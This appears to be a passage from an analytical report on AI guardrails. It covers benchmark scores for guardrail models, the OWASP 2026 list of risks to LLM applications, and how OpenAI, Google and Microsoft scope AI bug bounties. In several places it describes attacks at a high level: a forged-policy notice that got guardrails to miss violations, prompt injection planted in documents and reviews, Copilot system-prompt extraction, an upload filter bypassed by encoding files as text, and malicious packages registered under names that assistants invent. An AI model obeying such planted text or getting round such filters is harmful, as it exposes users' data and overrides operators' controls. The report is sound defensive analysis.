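| Finance | 90.4 (Granite Guardian 3B) | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 89.1 (MDJudge 2) | 80.2 | 3.3 |
| Human resources, service companies | 84.6 (Granite Guardian 5B) | 55.7 | 4.4 |
| GDPR | 81.7 (MDJudge 2) | 43.6 | 0.5 |
| Law | 80.2 (Granite Guardian 3B) | 46.0 | 0.6 |
| Education | 80.0 (Granite Guardian 3B) | 56.7 | 3.3 |
| Social media, messaging | 76.8 (LLM Guard) | 39.1 | 20.2 |
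| EU AI Act | 67.9 (Granite Guardian 3B) | 28.3 | 2.5 |
| Code generation | 64.0 (Granite Guardian 5B) | 44.3 | 0.3 |

IBM's Granite Guardian models score highest in six of the nine rows. But the best score for the EU AI Act is barely above what a guardrail would get by flagging everything, and the best score for code is below that baseline.

Microsoft caught none of the finance violations, which is not very surprising because its four harm categories don't cover insider trading or money laundering. Amazon, which has a misconduct category, caught 53 per cent. A bank could raise that figure by adding denied topics, but the test covered only default settings.

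New versions of a guardrail can lose abilities as well as gain them. On Instagram's rules, Meta's Llama Guard improved from an average F1 of 29.4 in its first version to 60.5 in its fourth. Between the second and fourth versions, however, its score fell from 64.4 to 6.0 on the GDPR and from 47.8 to 5.3 on the EU AI Act. A company that upgraded to get better social media moderation would have lost nearly all its ability to flag requests that violate either law. These declines don't fit Kang and colleagues' conclusion that coverage broadens as such models develop.

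Poly-Guard also reports that the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average score than the larger one (48.5 against 42.3), and suggests that a small model with good training data can be the better choice. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because the small model scored between 46 and 52 in every domain, about the same as random guessing.

Scores also vary widely between categories within one policy. On Instagram's rules, Kang and colleagues report an average F1 of 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. Averaging their individual results for all 19 guardrails gives about 64 and 24, a similar gap. Suppliers have worked on hate speech for years, while fewer of them list impersonation as a harm.

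### The same address on social media and in a personnel office

Kang and colleagues point out that a privacy violation means something different on social media than in human resources. If an angry former colleague posts "Maria Lopez has moved to 14 Hill Street" under a photograph of her, a platform that bans the publication of private addresses should remove it. If a payroll clerk types the same sentence so that an assistant can update Lopez's record, the clerk's employer wants it to go through. A filter that treats every name and address as a privacy risk would correctly flag the post but would also wrongly flag the clerk's update.

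A looser filter would not solve the problem. A manager might ask the same assistant why Maria was off sick last month. The question contains no address or account number, but the employer's privacy rules may well forbid answering it. Whether the assistant should answer depends on who is asking and what that person is entitled to know, and the text of the question includes neither.

### What a good score would prove about compliance

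A high score on Poly-Guard shows that a guardrail can recognise text that breaks rules like those in the test. How much this helps with compliance depends on whether the rule is a company's own policy, a law about what people may say or publish, or a duty on the organisation itself.

A company writes its own content policy and can settle any doubtful case. For example, a bank that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss rival banks can decide whether a comparison website counts as a rival and adjust the filter to match. With enough testing, a filter may enforce most of the policy.

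Courts ultimately decide whether text is unlawful, and the answer often depends on facts outside the text. For example, Aesthetify's chatbot broke German law by calling the company's directors specialists when they lacked that qualification. A filter can flag such a claim for someone to check, but it can't establish whether a doctor has the qualification.

A text filter cannot fulfil an organisation's duties to assess, document and report, which may not concern any particular message. The GDPR, for example, requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance and normally to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours. The EU AI Act adds other duties for some systems. Keeping chatbot records, which the bank failed to do, is another duty that a filter cannot fulfil.

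Poly-Guard's finance and law tests leave out most of these duties. Kang and colleagues told the model that extracted the rules to ignore routine compliance, such as checks on customers' identities, and to keep only cases where someone asks an AI model for help with something malicious, illegal or unethical. This is a sensible choice for a test of text filters, but it means that IBM's 90.4 in finance measures how well a guardrail recognises requests for help with fraud or money laundering, not whether a bank has made the disclosures its regulator requires.

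Even the questions drawn from legislation test something slightly different from what the law prohibits. The EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, but asking about them is not an offence. If a law firm's assistant blocked every request that described such a system, the firm's lawyers couldn't use it to research why a client's plan was illegal.

### Copyright matching and masking personal data

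Some checks come closer to a legal rule. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM guardrail that compares text with a collection of documents the operator wants to protect. It first converts the text into lists of numbers to find similar passages quickly, then compares the words to detect exact or nearly exact copying.

A match doesn't prove infringement, even if the operator has no licence, because the copyright may have expired or the law may allow a quotation of that length. The absence of a match proves even less, because the passage may come from a book outside the collection. Tests of copyright categories can also contain very few examples. A public test set from the gaming company Roblox has 2,872 examples, but only one concerns intellectual property, so a guardrail's detection rate for that category can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

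OneShield also detects 13 types of personal data, such as names and bank account numbers, and can mask them or block the text. A separate component uses a template for each jurisdiction to choose the action. DeLuca and colleagues write that the details of the GDPR and California's law are "easily encoded" in these templates. This is plausible for a rule such as "mask card numbers", but much of the GDPR concerns why an organisation holds data and whether it has a legal basis, such as consent or a contract. Masking can also be the wrong response, because customers generally have a right to a copy of their own data.

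IBM gave such checks a more modest role on an open-source project called InstructLab. Its OneShield software scanned more than 1,200 contributions for violations of the project's code of conduct, and about ten people reviewed what it flagged. They confirmed potential violations in 8.25 per cent of the contributions. On data from the same project, the self-harm detector caught every real case, but only 30 to 38 per cent of its flags were correct. Without the reviewers, the project would have rejected many harmless contributions.

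### Guardrails that accept a customer's own policy

Developers have responded to the limits of fixed categories by building guardrails that customers can adapt. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets a company choose different categories and a different sensitivity for every request, to meet varying regulatory and cultural standards. Roblox went further by training a model to apply categories it had not seen before, which Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They argue that no single list of categories suits every product, since talk about dating may be acceptable in a service for adults but not in one for children.

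Several newer models accept whole rules in ordinary language. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a model trained on the same content under different rules, so that adding an exemption can change the correct answer from unsafe to safe. In tests with changing rules, the model's accuracy was 74.2 per cent, compared with 64.7 per cent for a general-purpose model. However, the model may label a risk safe if the current policy doesn't cover it. A bank that forgot to write a rule about self-harm could lose protection that a fixed filter would have provided.

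*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.5 per cent for a model that links each verdict to the clauses the text violates. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for organisations with many policies. The model searches a tree of policies for the one that applies, then judges the text against it. It judged 93.7 per cent of 7,033 cases correctly and took 58 milliseconds on average. The tests differ too much to show which model is better.

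A more demanding test gave much lower scores. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to identify every rule the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, found the exact set in 54.0 per cent of cases when the rules were independent of each other. Its score fell to 35.3 per cent when the policies included exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9 per cent when they also used invented concepts.

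One example shows why exceptions are hard to apply. A chatbot advises a user on using a named person's public posts but doesn't add that this is not legal advice, as a rule requires. An exception waives that rule because the user is under pressure from an editor and a deadline, but it requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until a lawyer has approved it. The chatbot doesn't do this, so it breaks the exception's requirement rather than the original rule. Legislation often contains exceptions with their own requirements.

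The strict scoring may understate how well the models would work in practice. The policies contain about 20 rules on average, and a mistake on any one of them counts as a failure. If mistakes were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 97 per cent of the time would get the whole set right in 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent, of cases. At 95 per cent accuracy, that falls to about 36 per cent. A bank could tolerate some of these mistakes if it only needs to know whether to block an answer, but not if it wants to record which rule the answer broke.

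Attackers may also be able to exploit written policies. In one attack that Kang and colleagues tested, a user adds a false notice that the old categories no longer apply and that only malicious code counts as unsafe. They automatically refined this and other attacks, then tried them on violations that five leading guardrails had all caught. Granite Guardian 5B then missed 92.8 per cent of the violations, while WildGuard, the most resistant, missed 19.8 per cent. A guardrail designed to follow whatever policy it receives could be especially vulnerable if it can't tell the operator's policy from one forged by a user.

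Even so, supporters can fairly argue that these guardrails narrow the gap between filters and rules. When a regulator changes a rule, the bank's lawyers can edit a sentence instead of waiting for a supplier to retrain a model. A verdict that names the broken rule is also more useful to an auditor than a confidence score for "misconduct", because the auditor can compare the rule with the law. These guardrails could close most of the gap for the bank's own content policy.

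For legal rules, somebody still has to interpret the law, write the policy and check facts such as consent. Staff also have to produce the bank's assessments and reports, though the guardrail's records may support them. The compliance team would probably write the policy, and the security team would have to make sure no customer could add a rule to it.

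## OWASP's 2026 list: factual errors ranked as a security risk

A company that doesn't want to write its own rules for a chatbot can start from a published list of risks, such as the one from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten main security risks to websites. In August 2026 it published the third edition of a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP (2026) calls the entries the "most critical security risks" to such applications, but the seventh is misinformation, which includes ordinary mistakes like the one Air Canada's chatbot made about refunds.

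The list has no legal force. OWASP calls it an "awareness document" and a starting point for developers. However, Respan (2026), a company that sells software for testing AI agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's publications as a baseline. An entry's rank can therefore affect where a company spends its security budget.

### The ten entries

The table gives the 2026 entries in order, with the previous ranks from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

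| 2026 rank | Entry | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data leaves through a channel nobody authorised | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system does damage because it has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
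| 4 | Supply chain | A model, data set or other component from outside is not what it claims to be | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data or the model so that it misbehaves | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets somebody copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A wrong but credible output influences a person, a workflow or an agent | 9 |
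| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Somebody extracts the developer's instructions or other hidden material | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search expose documents or give the model the wrong ones | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

The ranks are relative, so a fall doesn't mean a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling dropped five places even though OWASP widened the entry to cover insecure code written by AI assistants.

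### A vote weighted against 6,639 incidents

Practitioners' votes alone determined the ranking in earlier editions. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project began, and that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to influence it.

The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public databases of software vulnerabilities and from a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk, and 6,639 records, or 86 per cent, had enough detail to be sorted. In the final ranking, the vote counts for three-quarters and the incident record for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

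These weights don't fully explain the order. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but eleventh or lower by incidents, so the weighted average of its ranks would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked about the same in both, would average about 2 and take first place. The project probably combined scores instead of ranks, in which case a large lead in the vote could have kept prompt injection first.

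### Why the incident record contains few injections and many errors

Misinformation had the largest gap between the two rankings: voters put it near the bottom, but it was near the top by number of incidents. Prompt injection ranked higher in the vote than by number of incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", and Coker quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

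This is plausible, since a bank that stops a planted instruction has no breach to report. But the count would also be low if few criminals had tried. OWASP would need the number of attempts to distinguish between these explanations, and companies rarely publish it. Companies work hard to prevent data leaks, yet disclosure ranks high by incidents, so strong defences don't always keep a risk out of the databases.

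Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are advancing faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better detection probably doesn't explain the low count, though limits on what models can access might.

A simpler explanation is that factual errors happen without an attacker. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 300,000 answers a month and 1 per cent are wrong, which makes 3,000 errors. If fraudsters make 200 injection attempts in the same month and 5 per cent succeed, there are only 10 successful attacks, even though the success rate is five times the error rate. If one in 1,000 of each becomes public, the databases will gain three errors a month from this bank and one attack about every eight years.

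Factual errors are also easier to notice than planted instructions. A customer whom a chatbot wrongly told that a mortgage has no fee will find out when the bank charges it, but the victim of a planted instruction may never learn why the chatbot displayed a particular link.

Even when someone discovers a prompt injection, it may be recorded as something else. Vulnerability databases often name the coding defect or the damage, neither of which shows that the attacker used a prompt. The official title of Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw, for example, mentions only information disclosure, so a classifier relying on the title would count it under the second entry on OWASP's list instead of the first.

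The two kinds of database also count different things. A vulnerability database normally has one record for each flaw, however many people it affects and whether or not anyone has exploited it. EchoLeak is one record although it exposed many companies. Researchers and software suppliers file most of these records. Databases of AI harms rely more on journalists and court cases, and each lawyer who cites an invented judgment can be counted as a separate incident. Most of the misinformation in OWASP's data probably comes from the harm database, so misinformation's high rank may partly depend on how many records the project took from each source.

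The vote has its own bias, because security practitioners deal with attackers, whereas a product or customer-service team usually hears about a wrong refund rule. Some voters may also have given errors a low vote because they thought errors were outside the list's scope as a security matter, not because they thought the risk was small. Commercial interests may play a part too. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) names several sponsors that sell AI security products, and Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam.

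Neither measure shows which risk costs more. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* concludes from the incident record that "the most expensive failures are the ones with no attacker", but the published ranking is based on the number of incidents, not their cost. Giving out the wrong opening hours a thousand times could cost a bank less than one emptied account. The count shows that factual errors regularly cause enough trouble for someone to record them, but it is much weaker evidence that injection is rare.

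### The argument over misinformation as a security risk

OWASP has changed its reasons for including the entry. In 2023 it was called Overreliance and concerned users who trusted a model too much. The 2025 edition renamed it Misinformation and focused on the false output. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition puts more emphasis on cases where "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action".

In Invicti's example, a developer asks an AI assistant to check some code for problems. The assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. An agent with permission to change the live system might instead try to fix the imaginary flaw and break something that worked. Similarly, a bank could lose money without being attacked if its agent misread a fee rule and refunded 4,000 customers who had paid the right amount.

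OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes how attackers can also exploit errors that models make by themselves. Programmers often build software from free packages of code that others have published, and AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker asks popular assistants for help with common tasks, notes which invented names recur, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. The next programmer who follows the assistant's advice installs the malicious code.

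Suppose the assistant invents a package in one answer out of 500. At first the programmer only gets an error message, because there is nothing to install. Once the attacker has registered the name, the same mistake gives the attacker access to the programmer's computer. The assistant's average error rate doesn't measure this danger, because it stays the same when an attacker picks out the mistakes worth exploiting.

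Other entries on the list can also occur without an attacker. Confidential data often leaks because a user typed it in by accident. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a company's budget just as an attacker can. Even prompt injection, as OWASP defines it, can come from a legitimate user whose words unintentionally change the model's behaviour. If OWASP removed misinformation because it needs no attacker, OWASP would have to explain why these cases could stay.

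The argument against listing factual errors as a security risk is that their usual cause, test and remedy don't involve an attacker. OWASP's own 2025 examples include Air Canada's chatbot and a case in which patients successfully sue the owner of an inaccurate medical chatbot. OWASP writes that in the medical case "there is no need for an active attacker".

Security testing is also poorly suited to finding such errors. Respan's testing software attacks an agent and marks each attempt as refused, partial or successful. That works for a request to reveal somebody's account details, which the agent should refuse. But the agent should answer a customer who asks about the mortgage fee, and a tester needs the current price list to check whether the answer is right.

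Some of the adversarial cases already fit other entries on the list. If a fraudster plants a false telephone number in a document that the bank's chatbot searches, the chatbot will repeat it to customers. The answer is misinformation, but the attack fits data poisoning, and the bank has to find out who can edit its documents. The invented packages are harder to assign to another entry. The malicious package is a supply-chain problem, but the attack works only because the assistant recommends a package that did not exist.

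The entry is therefore most useful for systems that act on a model's output or install what it recommends. For a chatbot that only answers questions, a wrong fee is a reliability failure, and calling it a security risk mainly changes who handles it. This may help a company where nobody was checking the answers. It could also leave the checking to a security team that doesn't know the fees, while the mortgage team assumes someone else is doing it.

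### Different advice for the two entries

Coker reports that OWASP gives much the same advice on prompt injection as the NCSC, which is to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go. For misinformation, OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. The 2025 entry also suggested human review, user training, and clear labels on AI-generated content.

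Each set of advice does little for the other problem. A bank's chatbot could still quote the wrong mortgage fee after losing every permission, and a perfect price list wouldn't prevent a fraudster from planting a link through a payment reference.

Reducing factual errors can also conflict with security. The first remedy in OWASP's 2025 misinformation entry is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. Those passages could contain planted instructions. Invicti warns that an injection stored in such a collection can affect every later conversation that draws on it. If a bank adds customer reviews to give its chatbot more information, a stranger could plant instructions in a review. The bank can avoid most of this risk by using only documents that its own staff control, but the chatbot will then have less information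 to draw on.

The advice on errors and the advice on attacks overlap when a model can take actions. Suppose a model proposes a £5,000 refund, and ordinary software checks the amount against the customer's payment history before releasing the money. The software will stop a refund the customer isn't owed, whether the model made a mistake or followed a fraudster's instruction. This supports the list's general advice, quoted by Invicti, to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when somebody fools the model.

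Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with that advice in principle but expects companies to misread it as a call for more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that an agent never behaves quite the same way twice, so nobody can approve all its behaviour in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their cause and let the system adapt. This approach should work well for factual errors, because a bank that learns of one wrong fee can correct the source before most customers ask about it. The approach is riskier against an attacker, who could empty an account before the bank reacts.

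### What a product that "covers the OWASP Top 10" has claimed

A supplier that says its guardrail covers the OWASP Top 10 is claiming, at most, that the product has some feature related to each entry. The supplier has not said how many attacks or errors those features catch, or how many legitimate messages they block. The list describes risks and offers advice, so the supplier is not claiming to meet a set of requirements either.

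The claim also needs a date, because "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. A bank that uses the 2026 list to read a test report based on the 2025 list could wrongly conclude that the tester had checked its spending limits rather than its agent's permissions.

A product that only checks text can't address all ten risks. It may detect planted instructions, mask confidential data or compare an answer with a source. It can't check whether somebody tampered with a model before the bank downloaded it, or whether an agent has permission to delete records it only needs to read. Respan notes that tests for supply-chain and poisoning risks need access to the systems that build and store models, not just a conversation with the agent. It advises testers to report any category they couldn't test as untested instead of counting it as a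 pass.

Suppliers' summaries of the list can also be misleading. Meiri (2026) wrote *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* for Akamai, an internet company that sells a firewall for AI. The article says that hidden context exposure has "risen in prominence". OWASP widened that entry, but its rank fell from seventh to eighth.

For misinformation, a buyer should ask what the product compares answers with. A supplier might count a grounding check, a warning label or a filter for conspiracy theories as coverage of the seventh entry, but only the grounding check has much chance of catching a wrong mortgage fee.

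Even a product that addressed every risk on the list would leave a gap for many current systems. According to Respan, the list covers models as components of an application. For models that can use tools, remember earlier sessions and affect other systems, OWASP refers developers to a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. A chatbot that looks up customers' accounts already uses a tool, so the bank would need to check the product against both lists.

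## Bug bounties at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft: which team owns a failure

OWASP's list covers both hijacked agents and wrong answers, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft usually pay outsiders only for reporting hijacked agents. All three run *bug bounties*, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who find a flaw in a company's products and report it privately. Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout* (Endicott, 2026) attributes Microsoft's record total partly to AI tools that have helped researchers find more flaws.

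Each programme has a *scope*, a list of the flaws it accepts. Staff must assess any report within the scope and get the flaw repaired if it is real. Other reports go to another team or to nobody. The scope is therefore one of the few public documents that show which failures a company assigns to its security staff.

Many AI companies have no such document. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined 264 companies with substantial AI products. Of these, 40 per cent paid for reports, 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

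### OpenAI's security and safety programmes

OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). The rules made the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a verifiable effect on security (quoted in TechTarget). Bugcrowd, the company that helped run the programme, said this was because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and addressing them often takes substantial research (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

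In March 2026 OpenAI added a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for serious abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The main category is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's data. The programme also covers agents that misbehave at scale on OpenAI's own website, responses that reveal proprietary information, and ways to evade an account ban. But if a flaw lets users reach data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants the report to go to the security programme.

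Lin and colleagues divide safety from security by intent, which would put most of this "safety" list under security, since someone who plants instructions to steal data is plainly an adversary. OpenAI may instead be dividing the work by what has to change, though it doesn't give this as its reason. In an access-control fault, software gives someone data their account has no right to, and an engineer can correct the check. When an attacker hijacks an agent, every permission check may have worked, because the agent was allowed to read the email it leaked. Staff from both programmes assess the reports and can move one from safety to security "depending on scope and ownership", so it may not matter much if a researcher picks the wrong form.

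OpenAI accepts a hijacking report only if the behaviour occurs at least 50 per cent of the time. This makes reports easier to confirm and repairs easier to test. If an attack worked half the time before a repair, ten failed attempts in a row afterwards are strong evidence that the repair works, because the chance of that result without a repair is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. For an attack that worked 2 per cent of the time, that chance is 82 per cent, and OpenAI would need about 150 failed attempts in a row to bring it below 5 per cent.

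The threshold is a poor measure of danger, though. A fraudster who sends a hidden instruction to 1,000 bank customers, with a 10 per cent chance of success each time, can expect 100 victims, yet the attack would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI could also run 150 automated trials cheaply, so the rule probably does more to save report reviewers' time than to measure danger.

OpenAI's public programme still excludes jailbreaks, such as one that produces rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI handles jailbreaks involving a few severe harms in private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000, more than the top reward in its original security programme. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

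### Google's exclusion of content problems

In 2023, Google published criteria for which AI flaws it would pay people to report. It accepted prompt injections that a victim can't see and that change the victim's account. It excluded copyright complaints and false or forbidden content that people produce in their own sessions, such as through jailbreaks or hallucinations. Google already had separate reporting channels for the issues it excluded.

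The table includes one rule that applies directly to guardrails: Google accepted reports of inputs that reliably cause a security control to misclassify something, if an attacker could exploit the mistake. Someone who found a wording that always got planted instructions past a detector might therefore have earned a reward, but not someone who got a rude joke past a content filter, even if the detector and the filter had the same kind of defect.

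These criteria belonged to Google's programme for abuse, which it distinguished from security. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that a security loophole "requires a fix", whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". For example, letting people find friends by uploading their contacts is useful, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a huge database. Google would keep the feature and add a limit.

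In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Two of its managers admitted that the scope of rewards "wasn't always clear" before, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The highest basic reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000. One panel now judges both abuse and security reports and pays whichever reward is higher, so researchers no longer lose money if Google's staff disagree about how to classify a flaw.

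Google's programme still excludes content problems. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's explanation that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because it is meant to encourage researchers to report security and abuse issues directly to Google and to reward them promptly. Google asks people to report bad content through each product's feedback function, with details of the model and the context.

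Press accounts disagree about whether Google's new AI bug bounty programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* both report that it excludes prompt injection and jailbreaks. TechRadar lists prompt injection among the flaws Google will pay for. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying attacks, and both are prompt injections. One causes Google Home to unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker.

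Google's staff have since confirmed that some injections qualify. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, an abstract for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo include data theft and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection". Google thus excludes injections that only produce bad content but accepts indirect ones that do something to a victim, so reports that it excludes all prompt injection are wrong. Some direct injections may also qualify, since the list of qualifying attacks includes switching on server features without authorisation, which a user might manage by typing a prompt.

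### Microsoft's severity table and the Copilot dispute

Microsoft also judges an injection by its effect. Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its "bug bar", the published scale it uses to rate reports, so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss severity in the same terms. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating falls to Important. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls the injection a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

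The table would rate the planted instruction that makes the bank's chatbot transfer a customer's money as Critical or Important. The one that only adds a fraudster's link to an answer might count as a content issue, although a customer who followed the link could lose just as much.

A real flaw in Copilot raises the same difficulty. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after two attempted fixes, hidden text in a document could still alter the figures in someone's report. Read literally, the table makes altered figures a content issue, but Microsoft evidently thought the flaw was worth trying to fix.

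These ratings matter because such reports are common. Microsoft (2025) describes indirect prompt injection as one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities researchers report to it.

In January 2026 Microsoft's approach led to a public dispute. John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, had reported four problems in Copilot, and Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities" (quoted by HackingPassion). According to the security company TecnetOne, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to extract the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions. He had also got a forbidden file type past Copilot's upload filter by encoding it as text, and had run commands inside the isolated environment where Copilot executes code.

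Microsoft replied that Russell had crossed no security boundary, because the effects stayed within his own session and he had gained no extra privileges or access to data he wasn't allowed to see. Microsoft's table also lists system prompt extraction as out of scope, whatever the prompt contains. OWASP doesn't regard an exposed system prompt as a vulnerability in itself, but it does see a risk if the prompt holds sensitive data or if the developer relies on it to enforce security rules.

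Others defended Copilot by arguing that the behaviour was a limitation of the technology, because language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. If so, Microsoft could probably have blocked them too, and the limitation doesn't explain why it hadn't.

Russell is more persuasive on that point, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The limitation would be a poor excuse in any case, because it also lay behind EchoLeak, which Microsoft treated as a vulnerability and fixed. EchoLeak differs in that it exposed other people's data. So did a later Copilot flaw found by the security company Varonis. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records that an attacker could use a crafted link to extract a user's data, and that Microsoft patched the flaw in August. Russell's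 comparison with Claude shows that Microsoft could improve Copilot, but not that anyone else was in danger.

Microsoft's position is weakest on the upload filter. An employer may rely on that filter to stop staff from giving Copilot certain kinds of file. An employee who bypasses it stays within their own session and attacks no other user, so a test based on harm to other users can miss that the employer has lost a control.

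### Four reports sent to three companies

The table shows where four reports would probably go under the published rules.

| Report | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak makes the model write rude text | Outside both public programmes | Product feedback, no reward | Content issue, with no security rating |
| A planted instruction makes an agent leak the user's email | Safety programme, if it works at least half the time | AI programme, up to $15,000 before bonuses | Security flaw, Critical or Important |
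| The model invents a fact | Normally outside both programmes | Product feedback, no reward | No entry in the table, so probably a content issue |
| A user can read another user's data | Security programme | General security programme, or the AI programme if the model is part of the flaw | Security flaw, with a rating that depends on the data and the method |

The companies agree on three of the reports but differ over the leaked email, which OpenAI treats as a safety matter and Microsoft treats as a security matter. Google has a single panel, so it doesn't have to choose. A bank comparing the suppliers' "safety" records could therefore be comparing different things, because OpenAI's would include hijacked agents and Microsoft's would not.

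The general security programme in Google's last entry covers almost any service that, in Google's words, "handles reasonably sensitive user data". It has run since 2010, long before chatbots. The flaw it would cover here, which lets one customer see another's bank statement, also predates chatbots, and it hardly matters to either customer whether a language model was involved.

### Why a flaw suits a bounty better than a tendency

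Suppose a customer of the bank changes the account number in a web address and sees a stranger's statement. The bank can reproduce the fault by making the same change. A developer adds a check that the account belongs to the logged-in customer, and the bank repeats the test to confirm that the check works. It pays a reward only to the first person who reports the fault.

Bug bounties are poorly suited to invented facts. If a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and 1 per cent are wrong, people could report 100 wrong answers a day. Paying OpenAI's original minimum of $200 for each would cost the bank $20,000 a day, and correcting one answer would do little to prevent others. The bank could instead treat the tendency to invent facts as a single flaw, but that flaw is already well known, and programmes such as Google's don't pay for issues the company already knows about.

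Under Google's abuse rules, a technique for posting large numbers of fake Google Maps reviews without detection qualifies for a reward, but a report that one restaurant has fake reviews does not. Google's engineers can work on the gap in its defences that the technique reveals, whereas the restaurant is just another example of a known problem.

Whether a flaw can be fixed can't be the whole explanation, however. The NCSC doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection, yet all three companies accept reports of it. They can because a report often identifies a particular route, such as a link that carries data out, which engineers can close without fixing the model's underlying weakness. The next researcher may find another route, which would be a new flaw and could earn another reward.

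Companies also put more weight on harm when they explain their exclusions. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, eight companies excluded AI problems for lack of demonstrable impact and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned poor reproducibility, and only two said that they couldn't patch the problem. The policies' scopes follow a similar pattern. Of those that took a position on each problem, all nine accepted reports of improper access to data and ten of 14 accepted prompt injection, but only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks and one of seven accepted hallucinations.

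A company can also pay for reports of a tendency if it defines the test in advance. OpenAI's biological programme rewards a universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined challenge, rather than every dangerous answer, and may give smaller awards for partial success. The travel company Skyscanner gives researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias. A bank could similarly pay the first person to report each fee that its chatbot states wrongly. If its price list had 200 fees, it would pay at most 200 rewards, and the mortgage or cards team would know from each report which entry to check.

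### Problems that may have no owner

These scopes leave out the failures the public hears about most often. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving the companies in their study. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, but press bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

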